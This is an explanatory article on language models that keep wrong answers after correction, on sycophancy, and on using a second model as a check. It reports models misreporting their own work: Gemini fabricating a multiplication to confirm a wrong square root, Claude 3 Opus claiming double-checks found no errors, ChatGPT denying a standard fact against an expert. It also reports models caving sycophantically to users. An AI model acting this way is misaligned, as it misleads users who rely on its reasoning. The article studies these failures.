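# Language models that defend their own errors, and disagreement between models as a check

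## What resisting correction means and what a second model can show

A language model resists correction when it keeps a wrong answer or claim after receiving accurate information that it is wrong. This matters most when people rely on the model for reasoning they cannot easily check, such as a proof or a long calculation. A common remedy is to ask a second model the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. How useful the warning is depends on how the first model fails and whether the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

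A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model writes a reply one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. When the user sends a second message, the software gives the model the whole exchange so far, including its own first answer, and the model continues that text. An error in the first answer is therefore part of the text that the second answer depends on.

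The chat history need not be genuine. For *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) wrote mock answers to a physics question, placed one in the chat history as if the model had given it, and added a user's rebuttal in favour of a different answer. The question asked for the speed of a basketball at the foot of a ramp and offered three options. Without any history, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano chose 4.4 m/s in all 40 runs. After the planted exchanges, its choices were spread almost evenly over the three options. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort chose 3.4 m/s, which the researchers count as the expert answer, in every run, with or without a planted exchange.

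### Four failures around one error

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24. The model splits the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, adds the parts and answers 398. The second part should be 68, so the right answer is 408.

The model may fail to notice the slip. When the user asks it to check its work, it goes through the lines again and reports that they are correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, distinguished failing to find an error from being unable to fix it. Their models struggled to find logical mistakes, even unambiguous ones, but did better on all five reasoning tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was. Such a model would probably reach 408 if the user pointed to 17 × 4. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating errors even when they had a reference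 solution to compare with. Developers have since replaced most models of that period, so these results don't establish how large the problem is today.

The model may also notice its error and not say so, answering 398 with full confidence while something in its internal state marks the answer as doubtful. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mark by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of open models as they solved mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the classifier separated wrong solutions from right ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For four other models, the score on new problems was between 0.72 and 0.85. Yet the model's stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. "Noticing" is too strong a word for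 this, because the models made almost no use of the information that the classifier could extract. When the researchers had two of them retry only the problems they had got wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point.

Models can also point out a flaw in a question and still answer it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested five models on about 2,600 word problems that have no answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly gave an answer, it still mentioned the flaw about 70% of the time, compared with 42% for Microsoft's Phi-4. These figures are rough because they come from an automatic classifier with 75% accuracy. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found something similar in five languages, with models using affirmative phrasing to object to a user's false statement.

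Both are failures of self-correction, which means finding and repairing an error in one's own output without being told about it. The other two failures begin with feedback, which is information the model receives about an answer after giving it, ranging from just the word "wrong" to an explanation of the faulty step.

When told that 17 × 4 is 68, the model may apologise and agree, but then give 398 again or make a new mistake and give 418. In a chat reproduced in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a student debugging an assembly program repeatedly reports that the suggested solution does not work. ChatGPT apologises or thanks the student for their patience every time, but never provides a working fix. An apology is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues challenged 14 models on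 2,310 scenarios. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim. The challenges did not depend on whether the first answer was right, so in many of these cases the model was right to keep its claim.

Finally, the model may argue that the wrong answer is right. It replies that 17 × 4 is 58 because 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 18. A second false statement now supports the first, and the model will continue from text that contains both. This is the clearest form of resisting correction, though a model that says "you're right" and repeats 398 also resists it.

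### Resistance and sycophancy in the same model

Sycophancy is deferring to a user's view because the user holds it, even when the model was right. In the example, the model correctly answers 408, the user writes "I'm fairly sure it's 398", and the model agrees. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Perez and colleagues brought the term into AI research in 2022 and traced the behaviour to training on human ratings, which can reward winning approval over being truthful. Researchers have since used the term more broadly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates echoing a false claim from flattering the person who makes it, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition that doesn't require a factual error.

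The "because" in the definition is harder to test than it looks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, attached wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed them. Four current models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a wrong answer more often when a credible outside source backed it than when the user did. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its reply made little difference. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is largely a fault in the useful process of revising answers in light of new information, in which models give too much weight to the user's unsupported assertion.

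If that is right, a model can become less sycophantic simply by becoming harder to persuade, and their comparison of two Anthropic models suggests this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a source described as reliable took the same position, which was correct in half of the questions, the figures were 27% and 98%.

The same model can also show both resistance and sycophancy. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with advice supposedly from another model of stated accuracy. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The model was more likely to keep its first answer when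 it could see it. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Contrary advice had the opposite effect, and the model gave it too much weight. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants, while agreeing advice moved it about as far as it should. Which effect is stronger depends on the case, so the same model can resist correction in one exchange and give in too easily in the next. GPT-4o showed both effects on the latitude questions. It is less clear whether this accounts for resistance in longer reasoning, since *Feedback Friction* (2025) considered model confidence as a cause of resisted feedback and ruled it out.

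A test that counts only abandoned right answers will therefore reward a model that never changes anything. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, avoids this by measuring two rates after the same uninformative challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The cave rate k is the share of right answers that the model abandons, and the correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If the model's accuracy before the challenge is a, the challenge changes it by

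Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

For Qwen3-4B, with a = 0.66, c = 0.432 and k = 0.136, this comes to a gain of 5.7 percentage points when replies can run to 1,024 tokens. With only 96 tokens, the correction rate was 12.3% and accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that a model sometimes appears to resist correction only because it lacks room to redo the calculation. Lee tested only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters.

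Outside information usually helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback on naturally occurring conversations raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no successful self-correction in general tasks when a model only prompted itself for feedback, but good results when reliable feedback came from outside. A second model might supply that feedback when the user can't, for example because they don't know what 17 × 24 is.

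### What two answers can prove

The answering model is the one whose answer is in question, and the checking model is the one that tests that answer. If both answer the same question, there are four possible outcomes.

| Answering model | Checking model | Example | What the user sees | Result if conflict raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 408 and 408 | Agreement | A right answer passes |
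| Wrong | Right | 398 and 408 | Conflict | The error comes to light |
| Right | Wrong | 408 and 398 | Conflict | False alarm: a flag on a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 398 and 398, or 398 and 418 | Agreement or conflict | Missed error if the answers match; otherwise a flag, with no right answer to hand |

A user who sees 398 from one model and 408 from the other knows that at least one is wrong, because a product has only one value, but can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Agreement on its own proves even less. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have a perfect score, whereas two who agree on every answer could have any score, including zero.

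He extends the reasoning to counts. In one example, two graders, GPT-4 and the creators of a benchmark, sorted 25 pairs of model outputs into "first better", "second better" and "tie". From the number of times each grader used each label, and without an answer key, he showed that at least one of them was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one label. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), he builds alarms on this principle and claims that they produce no false positives. The claim is true of the group, since at least one member must be falling short, but an alarm can go off even when the answering model was right.

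Agreement between models can still be evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10 questions and both are right on 810. They agree on 820 answers, of which 1.2% are wrong, compared with 10% for one model alone. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions as the other's, they agree on 900 answers, of which 50, or 5.6%, are wrong. If all their errors fall on the same questions, they agree on every answer and 10% are wrong, the same as for one model alone.

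Two models have correlated errors when they make errors on the same questions, or in the same way, more often than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers have measured how common these errors are across hundreds of models on multiple-choice exams. How often wrong answers match also depends on the form of the question. Two unrelated mistakes in a multiplication will rarely produce the same number, but any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same.

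Two checkers can also agree often just because both approve almost everything. If each approves 95% of items at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in models that graded the safety of replies. The models shared a dominant label, such as "safe", which inflated raw agreement without making the grades reliable.

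### Three ways to consult a second model

The checking model can solve the problem from scratch. It receives only the question, such as "What is 17 × 24?", and someone compares its answer with the first model's. Because it never sees the first model's faulty reasoning, any errors the two share must come from elsewhere, such as similar training. This method requires that the checking model can solve the problem itself and that the answers can be compared. Numbers are easy to compare, but proofs are harder because two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ in every line.

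The checking model can instead judge the first answer. It reads the question and the working that ends in 398, then returns a verdict and may identify the line with the error. This method suits proofs, and it can expose a bad step behind a correct result. But the checking model has the false line 17 × 4 = 58 in its context, and it can overlook the slip just as the answering model did. Cross-model disagreement means any conflict between the answering model's answer and the checking model's answer, verdict or probabilities, so it includes this case. Researchers use the probabilities when they skip the verdict and measure how probable the text of the first answer is under the checking model.

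The two models can also argue, with the checking model's objection going back to the answering model for a reply, possibly over several rounds. Because the answering model now receives feedback, every failure described above becomes possible again. It may defend 398, or concede the error and then repeat 398. If it had started with the correct answer, 408, it might give that up when a confident but mistaken critic objected. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the advice that Gemma overweighted was attributed to another model, so a model can yield this way without a human critic. If the two models end on the same number, their answers are no longer independent, because each has read the other's.

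## Recorded conversations: ChatGPT on a set theory proof, the Alice puzzle and a false square root

Few people can check a proof in advanced set theory, but Asaf Karagila, a set theorist at the University of Leeds, could judge what a chatbot wrote about one because he had helped to write the proof. In 2026 he gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2, a link to his paper and asked where the mistake was in the "incorrect proof" of one of the paper's results. He knew of no mistake, and a journal had accepted it. Karagila describes the exchange in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*.

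### The claim about the smallest measurable cardinal

*The first measurable can be the first inaccessible cardinal* (Gitik, Hayut and Karagila, 2024) compares two kinds of very large infinite size. A cardinal is the size of a set, and infinite sets come in many sizes. Roughly, a cardinal is inaccessible if the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it from below. An uncountable cardinal κ is measurable if every subset of κ can be labelled either large or small so that the complement of a large set is small, single points are small, and the overlap of fewer than κ large sets is still large. Such a labelling is called a measure on κ.

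The axiom of choice allows infinitely many selections at once. It implies that every measurable cardinal has many inaccessible cardinals below it, so the smallest measurable cardinal cannot also be the smallest inaccessible one. Gitik and colleagues show how to build a universe of sets without the axiom in which the two are the same, starting from the very strong assumption that a "κ⁺⁺-supercompact" cardinal exists.

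They also prove, in the other direction, that any universe in which the two cardinals coincide must contain a smaller universe, an inner model, where o(κ) ≥ κ + 1. The Mitchell order of κ, written o(κ), ranks cardinals by how their measures are layered. It is 0 if κ has no measure, 1 if κ has measures in a single layer, and at least 2 if one measure appears inside a universe built from another. Hayut and Karagila had proved only o(κ) ≥ 2 in *Small measurable cardinals* (2022). The supercompact cardinal is thus an upper bound on the strength that the situation requires, and the Mitchell order gives a lower bound, which is what Karagila's question concerned.

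### The model's objections and Karagila's replies

ChatGPT began with a vague summary. It wrote that the argument would need a κ⁺⁺-supercompact cardinal and that the best known result was o(κ) ≥ 2. Both statements came from real papers, and Karagila credits the model with finding them. But the supercompact cardinal belongs to the upper bound, and the bound of 2 was out of date, since a footnote in Hayut and Karagila's own paper announces a stronger one.

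Karagila asked for clarification, and ChatGPT broke the proof into steps. It claimed that one step showed that K, the inner model used in the proof, computes cardinals correctly, so κ must be both the least measurable and the least inaccessible cardinal in K. The proof contains no such step, and could not, because the axiom of choice holds in K and prevents κ from being both. Karagila replied that the proof did not seem to do this and that it relied on repeated use of Mitchell's covering lemma, a theorem about how closely K approximates the sets outside it.

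The model called this "exactly the right pressure point" and agreed that cardinal correctness was not the problem. It then claimed that the mistake was in the use of the covering lemma, because the authors had not exhibited the coherent sequence of measures needed for o(κ) ≥ κ + 1. It defended this claim by telling Karagila that a normal measure concentrating on cardinals of order at least α does not guarantee o(κ) > α.

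Karagila objected several times, each time saying that the reply confused him and citing a relevant definition or theorem. The model held to its claim and at one point wrote that normality did not matter. By the time he ran out of tokens and the chat ended, the model had changed its explanation of the mistake but still concluded that there was one.

### Why the disputed step holds

Mathematicians can use a measure U on κ to build a second universe, the ultrapower M. Functions on κ represent the objects of M. A statement about these objects is true in M exactly when it is true of the functions' values at almost every λ below κ, meaning on a set that is large under U. U is normal when the function that sends each λ to itself represents κ. U concentrates on a set when that set is large under U.

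Suppose U is normal and concentrates on {λ < κ : o(λ) ≥ α}, where α is below κ. Then o(λ) ≥ α for almost every λ. The function λ ↦ λ represents κ, and the constant function with value α represents α, so o(κ) ≥ α holds in M.

The next step goes from M back to the original universe. The Mitchell order places a measure W below U when W belongs to the ultrapower built from U. The measures on κ that belong to M are therefore exactly those below U. M ranks them as the original universe does, because it contains every subset of κ. The order of κ inside M thus equals the rank of U, written o(U), and o(U) ≥ α. By definition, o(κ) is greater than the rank of every normal measure on κ, which gives

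o(κ) ≥ o(U) + 1 ≥ α + 1 > α.

The case α = 1 shows the idea with less notation. If almost every λ below κ is measurable, then κ is still measurable inside M. So M contains a measure W on κ, which means that W lies below U and κ has at least two layers of measures.

The normality of U matters from the start of this argument. Without it, the function λ ↦ λ would represent some ordinal above κ, and the statement about almost every λ would describe that ordinal instead of κ.

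It would have been reasonable to doubt the ultrapower for a different reason. The rule that connects truth in M with truth almost everywhere can fail without the axiom of choice. Gitik and colleagues deal with this by showing that the part of their measure that concerns K belongs to K, where the axiom holds.

Their proof then takes a set C of singular cardinals that is unbounded below κ and contains its own limit points below κ. (A cardinal is singular if it is the limit of a shorter sequence of smaller cardinals.) They take the limit points of C, then the limit points of those, and so on. After α rounds, the covering lemma shows that every remaining cardinal that is regular (not singular) in a certain inner model has order at least α in K. For every α below κ, the set of these cardinals is large with respect to the measure. Therefore κ has order at least κ in the ultrapower, and the measure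 itself adds one, which gives κ + 1.

Other mathematicians have since built on the result. *A Note on a Theorem of Apter* (2026) cites the bound as proved and asks again whether it can be improved. The claim that ChatGPT denied is a general fact about normal measures, so it would hold even if the paper contained a mistake elsewhere, which journal acceptance and later citation don't rule out.

### A question that presupposed a mistake

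Karagila told the model in his first message that the proof was incorrect, and nothing in his account suggests that he later withdrew this. He disputed each alleged mistake while presenting himself as a confused reader. The model was therefore sycophantic in continuing to look for a mistake, as his first message had led it to do, but it also resisted his later objections. The resistance is clearest on the Mitchell order, where the model kept denying a standard fact after Karagila had cited the definitions. His premise did not require this, since it was only that the proof contained a mistake somewhere.

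On another day he opened a temporary chat, so that ChatGPT could not draw on the earlier conversation, and asked for an analysis of the proof, without hinting that anything was wrong with it. ChatGPT did what he calls an "okayish job" and reported that the proof seemed to hold up. This fits the idea that the loaded question caused the trouble, but there was only one chat of each kind, and ChatGPT could have approved a published proof without understanding it.

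Jie Chen, a machine learning researcher, describes a similar contrast in *A subtly wrong proof that ChatGPT generated*. He considered random vectors that follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix K. The function relu replaces each negative entry with zero, and the matrix C holds the average products of the resulting entries. Chen wanted to know whether C₁ − C₂ is always positive semidefinite when K₁ − K₂ is. A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite when vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v.

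When Chen asked ChatGPT to prove the statement, it wrote a fluent proof, though the statement is false. The proof replaces relu with a smooth curve, then sharpens the curve until it becomes relu again. One term involves the curve's second derivative, which is concentrated in an ever narrower region around zero. The proof drops this term because the normal distribution has less and less mass in that region. But the derivative grows as fast as the region shrinks, so the term need not vanish and can be negative. Months later, Chen asked ChatGPT whether the statement was true, and it correctly answered no.

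Chen lists possible reasons for the change besides the wording. The model may have improved in the meantime, it may have learned from a counterexample in his group's preprint, or the two answers may differ only by chance.

The correct "no" also came with a faulty argument, which Chen reproduces as a valid counterexample. It compares a correlated pair of variables with an uncorrelated pair of larger variance, 1 + ε, and uses zero as the uncorrelated pair's average product after relu. That average must be positive, because relu's outputs are never negative and are often positive. With the correct value, (1 + ε)/(2π), the example no longer refutes the statement.

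A simpler example does refute it. It starts with two independent variables of variance 1 and raises the first variance to 4. K₁ − K₂ then has 3 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros off it, so it is positive semidefinite. C₁ − C₂ has 3/2 and 0 on its diagonal and 1/(2π) off it. It is not positive semidefinite, because a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros in the rest of that row. A reader who checked only ChatGPT's final verdict would have missed the faulty example.

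### What two modes of Gemini answered

Karagila also consulted Google's Gemini 3. In "thinking" mode, the model at first mixed up the paper's authors but described its content correctly. It then suggested, citing a discussion on the website MathOverflow, that a single measurable cardinal was enough for the result. When he asked for a reference, its corrected answer was that a single measurable cardinal is enough to make the least measurable cardinal the least Mahlo cardinal, a stronger kind of inaccessible cardinal. Hayut and Karagila had indeed proved this. Gemini's conclusion was that the proof was probably correct and that mathematicians seemed to have accepted it.

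The "Pro" mode reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2. The paper has a Theorem 3.2 but no Lemma 3.2, although it mentions a "Lemma 3.2" in a citation of another paper by Karagila. When told that the lemma did not exist, Gemini replied that a revision had removed it. After another objection, it said the problem was in the upper bound instead, which Karagila had not asked about, and that the lower bound was correct.

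A user who checked ChatGPT's answer with Gemini would therefore have seen the two models disagree in one Gemini mode and initially agree in the other, where both wrongly objected to the same proof. The favourable verdict also relied partly on the paper's reception, which is different evidence from a check of the proof's steps. Karagila does not print the question he gave Gemini, so its wording may explain some of the contrast with ChatGPT. The evidence against the Pro mode's objection was a detail that anyone with the paper could look up.

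### The Alice puzzle

The second recorded conversation is about a puzzle that needs no special knowledge. Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's four sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is five. In general, if Alice has M sisters and all the siblings share the same parents, her brother has M + 1 sisters.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, put four versions of this puzzle, differing only in the numbers, to the leading models of the time. They used three styles of prompt and collected at least 30 answers for each combination. Most models were right less than 20% of the time, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+, were never right. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best with 65%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 43%.

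Accuracy varied widely around these averages. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and almost always right when she had one sister and four brothers. To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers instead asked how many girls there were in total, which also has the answer M + 1. Most models were right nearly every time, including some that had scored zero on the original question. They could count Alice as a girl and add one, but did not reliably do so when asked how many sisters her brother had.

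The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the puzzle. In the version with four sisters, even GPT-4o gave 4 more often than the correct answer, 5, over 60 trials, so taking the majority of several answers would have confirmed the error. Checking with a second model from the same period would often have missed the error too, because other models also answered 4 most often.

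Many wrong answers to the Alice puzzle came with invented justifications. Command R+ defended its numbers by citing non-binary gender identities and culturally dependent ideas of family, and CodeLlama-70B refused to answer because of supposed ethical problems with the puzzle. Claude 3 Opus gave wrong solutions and added that the logic was sound and that double-checking had found no mistakes. The prompts account for some of this confidence, since one prompt style told the models to double-check their work and other prompts asked them to rate their confidence. The ratings are still informative because they were high for wrong answers.

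Nezhurina and colleagues then urged selected models to reconsider, both in conversation and with prompts for repeated self-checking. In most attempts, the models readily agreed to look for mistakes but failed to find or fix them. The researchers mostly asked the models to look again, so the results are better evidence of failed self-correction than of resistance to accurate feedback.

Developers have since replaced the models involved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 after the puzzle had become public, solved three of the four versions every time, but its success rate dropped sharply on a closely related puzzle about Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspected that its training data had included the original puzzle. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. It became nearly perfect on most versions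 of the original but still did poorly on the new puzzle.

Later "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate work before answering, did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview was close to perfect on the original puzzle and on a harder one about cousins. But on a puzzle about circles of colleagues, it answered correctly less than 60% of the time with one choice of number and more than 80% with another. On the same puzzle, the accuracy of o3-mini, from early 2025, dropped from over 90% to under 10% when a single number changed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy ranged from nearly 100% to 20% on a version about friends.

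The paper tested no models newer than these, so its results don't show how current ones would do. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), a paper on having a model arrange its reasoning as a graph, includes a correct answer to a version with four brothers and three sisters. That answer is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't establish a success rate. The original puzzle has also been public for more than two years, so correct answers to it may now come from memorization.

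### A false check on a square root

Tomasz Machnik describes on his website a session in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a tool for running code, gave a wrong square root of 8,587,693,205 and supported it with an altered multiplication. He had seen this behaviour in Polish and reproduced it in a clean session.

Two multiplications are enough to locate the true root:

- 92,669² = 8,587,543,561, which is 149,644 below the target
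- 92,670² = 8,587,728,900, which is 35,695 above it

The root therefore lies between the two numbers, at about 92,669.807, so any answer above 92,670 is wrong. Squaring 92,670 correctly exposes the error, but a mistake in the multiplication can hide it. If 92,670² came out as 8,587,688,900, which differs from the true product in two digits and is 40,000 too low, the target would be 4,305 above it and the root would seem to be about 92,670.02. A reader who trusted the multiplication would then take a wrong answer as confirmed.

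Machnik attributes the behaviour to the pressure of training on human ratings, which he likens to a survival instinct. As a remedy, he recommends a long prompt telling the model that it has already won its competition with other models and can safely admit ignorance. He says simple instructions to admit uncertainty often failed in his tests.

The false check could have simpler explanations than fear of failure. Language models often make mistakes when multiplying two five-digit numbers without a calculator, and some of those mistakes will happen to support the answer already given. The order of writing may also contribute, because once the model has stated a root, a check that confirms it is a likely continuation. Earlier text alone, with no threat to the model, was enough to disrupt GPT-4.1-nano on the basketball question. Training may also have rewarded answers that look well supported,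 which would explain why the false check was persuasive.

One way to test these explanations is to ask for 92,670² in many fresh chats, and again in chats that already contain a wrong square root. If the product were wrong equally often in both, poor arithmetic would be enough to explain the session. If it were wrong mainly after the wrong root, and in the direction that supports it, the earlier text would be the likelier cause. A survival instinct would help explain the errors only if they also depended on what the model was told about its own fate, with everything else held fixed. Machnik's session doesn't make that comparison, and neither does the reported success of his long prompt, which changes the length, tone and content of the instructions at once.

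Unless someone supplies the true product and the model still keeps its answer, a false check is failed self-correction rather than resistance.

### One conversation as evidence

A single conversation can disprove a claim that something never happens. Karagila's chat shows that GPT-5.2 could keep denying a standard fact after an expert had cited the definitions. *The QMA Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a conversation with the opposite outcome. GPT-5 Thinking gave him a confident answer that he could see was wrong. When he told it how he knew, it apologised and produced something better. After a few more rounds, within half an hour, it suggested a function that encoded the information he needed.

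Neither conversation shows how often a model behaves this way. Even if someone had picked Karagila's chat at random, one failure in one trial would be compatible with any failure rate from about 2.5% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. People also don't choose randomly which conversations to publish, since a surprising failure or an impressive success makes a better story than an ordinary exchange.

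Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) prints several answers to one puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother. Some name Keira, others name Clarissa, and one concludes that none of the three does. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have formed a different view of the model. Karagila's two ChatGPT sessions are therefore not enough to establish that his wording made the difference. If the wording had no effect and the model went wrong in half of all chats, a bad session followed by a good one would still occur a quarter of the time.

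A model's response can also depend on the user's account and earlier messages. In *Even more on AI and math*, two collaborators each asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to criticise the same proof. Both copies eventually accepted it, but one gave more compliments, while the other, used by the collaborator who had not written the proof, requested more precision.

Recorded conversations also go out of date quickly. Karagila ended his post by saying that nobody had yet obtained a serious result by asking ChatGPT to prove something from scratch. He hoped that AI would one day verify its own ideas with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. According to his *Blog posts from 2026*, OpenAI later that year released a preprint on the Partition Principle, an old problem about the axiom of choice, with a proof that ChatGPT had written in the proof assistant Lean. The preprint did not impress Karagila,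 and he declined to read the Lean proof.

Separating the effect of the wording from chance would require giving the same proof to the same model in many new chats, half with a loaded question and half with a neutral one. The test would also need proofs with real mistakes, because a model that approves every proof would score perfectly on Karagila's, which is correct. Measuring resistance to correction requires similar repetition with accurate feedback, as in the *Feedback Friction* experiment.

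## The Feedback Friction experiment: models told that they are wrong, and why

*Feedback Friction*, a paper by Dongwei Jiang and four colleagues at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tested models by repeatedly giving them feedback on their wrong answers. A model attempts a problem, and if its answer is wrong, a feedback model that can see the correct answer explains the error. The first model then tries again, with up to ten attempts in all. The models consistently stopped improving before they reached the correct solution, although the researchers had expected them to reach it if the feedback was nearly perfect.

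### How the experiment works

The answering models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking (its reasoning mode), and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The experiment had nine tasks:

- AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and MATH-500, a larger set of competition problems
- MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams (GPQA covers graduate-level science)
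- TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for short factual answers
- multiplication of two five-digit numbers, in ordinary decimal notation and in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation where the method is the same but the multiplication table is less familiar

From the second attempt on, the prompt contains the question and all the model's earlier answers, along with the feedback on each. The simplest feedback says only that the answer was wrong: "Your answer was incorrect. Please answer the question again." In a more informative version, the answering model writes its own feedback after reading the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. In the most informative version, a stronger model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, writes the feedback from the same material. The Llama models' accuracy rose with each step up in feedback quality, so they used some of the information in the explanations.

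An explanation that included the answer would turn the problem into copying. The researchers therefore told the feedback model not to reveal it, and a filter removed any correct option letter, name or number that still got through. In multiplication, the filter also hid the intermediate results. For 19,365 × 12,534, the feedback could show the split

(19,000 + 365) × (12,000 + 534)

but not the four products, which are 228,000,000, 10,146,000, 4,380,000 and 194,910. With those in hand, the model would only have had to add them up to get 242,720,910.

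Only unsolved problems go on to the next round, so accuracy cannot fall and right answers are never challenged. The experiment measures a repeated version of Lee's correction rate but has no counterpart to the cave rate. A model that dropped every answer as soon as anyone objected would therefore not score lower for doing so.

The researchers compared each model's final score with a target accuracy, the score it would have reached if it had followed all the feedback. The target can be below 100% because some feedback is wrong. For example, if a model solved 80 of 100 problems and misleading feedback caused 5 of its 20 failures, its target would be 95%, since following the sound feedback would have fixed the other 15. Final scores were 15–25% below the target on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA.

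### Resistance or inability

A model that still fails after ten attempts may accept that it was wrong but lack the skill to correct itself. In a multiplication problem, for example, it may make a new mistake each time it recalculates. A score that counts only right answers doesn't distinguish this model from one that repeats its first answer ten times.

To try to separate the causes, Jiang's team had OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges and classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made at the end. "Feedback resistance" was the largest category on all four tasks they report.

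| Task | Extended thinking | Feedback resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | No | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Yes | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | No | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

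Two people independently labelled a sample of 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini agreed with them 96% of the time. But o4-mini's instructions included two labels that overlap, one for problems beyond the model's knowledge and another for a model that fails to take in the feedback properly. A model that can't do the algebra in a step also fails to take in feedback about that step, so both labels can fit the same exchange. Agreement between o4-mini and people using the same labels therefore doesn't show which cause was at work.

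Some of the percentages also rest on few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 100% covers only those that Claude still got wrong after ten attempts. The 85.7% for GPQA with extended thinking could be six errors out of seven, and any other small total that fits is a multiple of seven. If it is six out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The TriviaQA figures are more reliable, because they must come from at least 76 errors without extended thinking and at least 46 with it.

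One of the paper's examples of resistance to feedback is doubtful. When asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat. The feedback implied that another cereal came first, but the model answered wheat again and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the exam's answer key may be wrong, in which case the model was right to keep its answer.

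Multiple-choice questions give better evidence of resistance, because a model can solve them by elimination. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that avoided the ones already marked wrong would reach the right answer by its fourth attempt, even without understanding the question or the explanation. Instead, the models repeatedly chose options they had been told were wrong. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, because they could have named another letter without knowing the answer.

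The researchers then tried to force the two Llama 4 models away from their earlier answers. They first raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, by 0.15 with every new attempt. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. As the temperature rose, the answers became more varied but rarely more correct.

Excluding earlier wrong answers worked better. The model wrote 25 answers at each attempt, also at rising temperatures, and the researchers discarded any that matched one of its earlier wrong answers. They then picked one of the remaining answers at random, or one of all 25 if none remained. Accuracy rose substantially but stayed below the target on every dataset.

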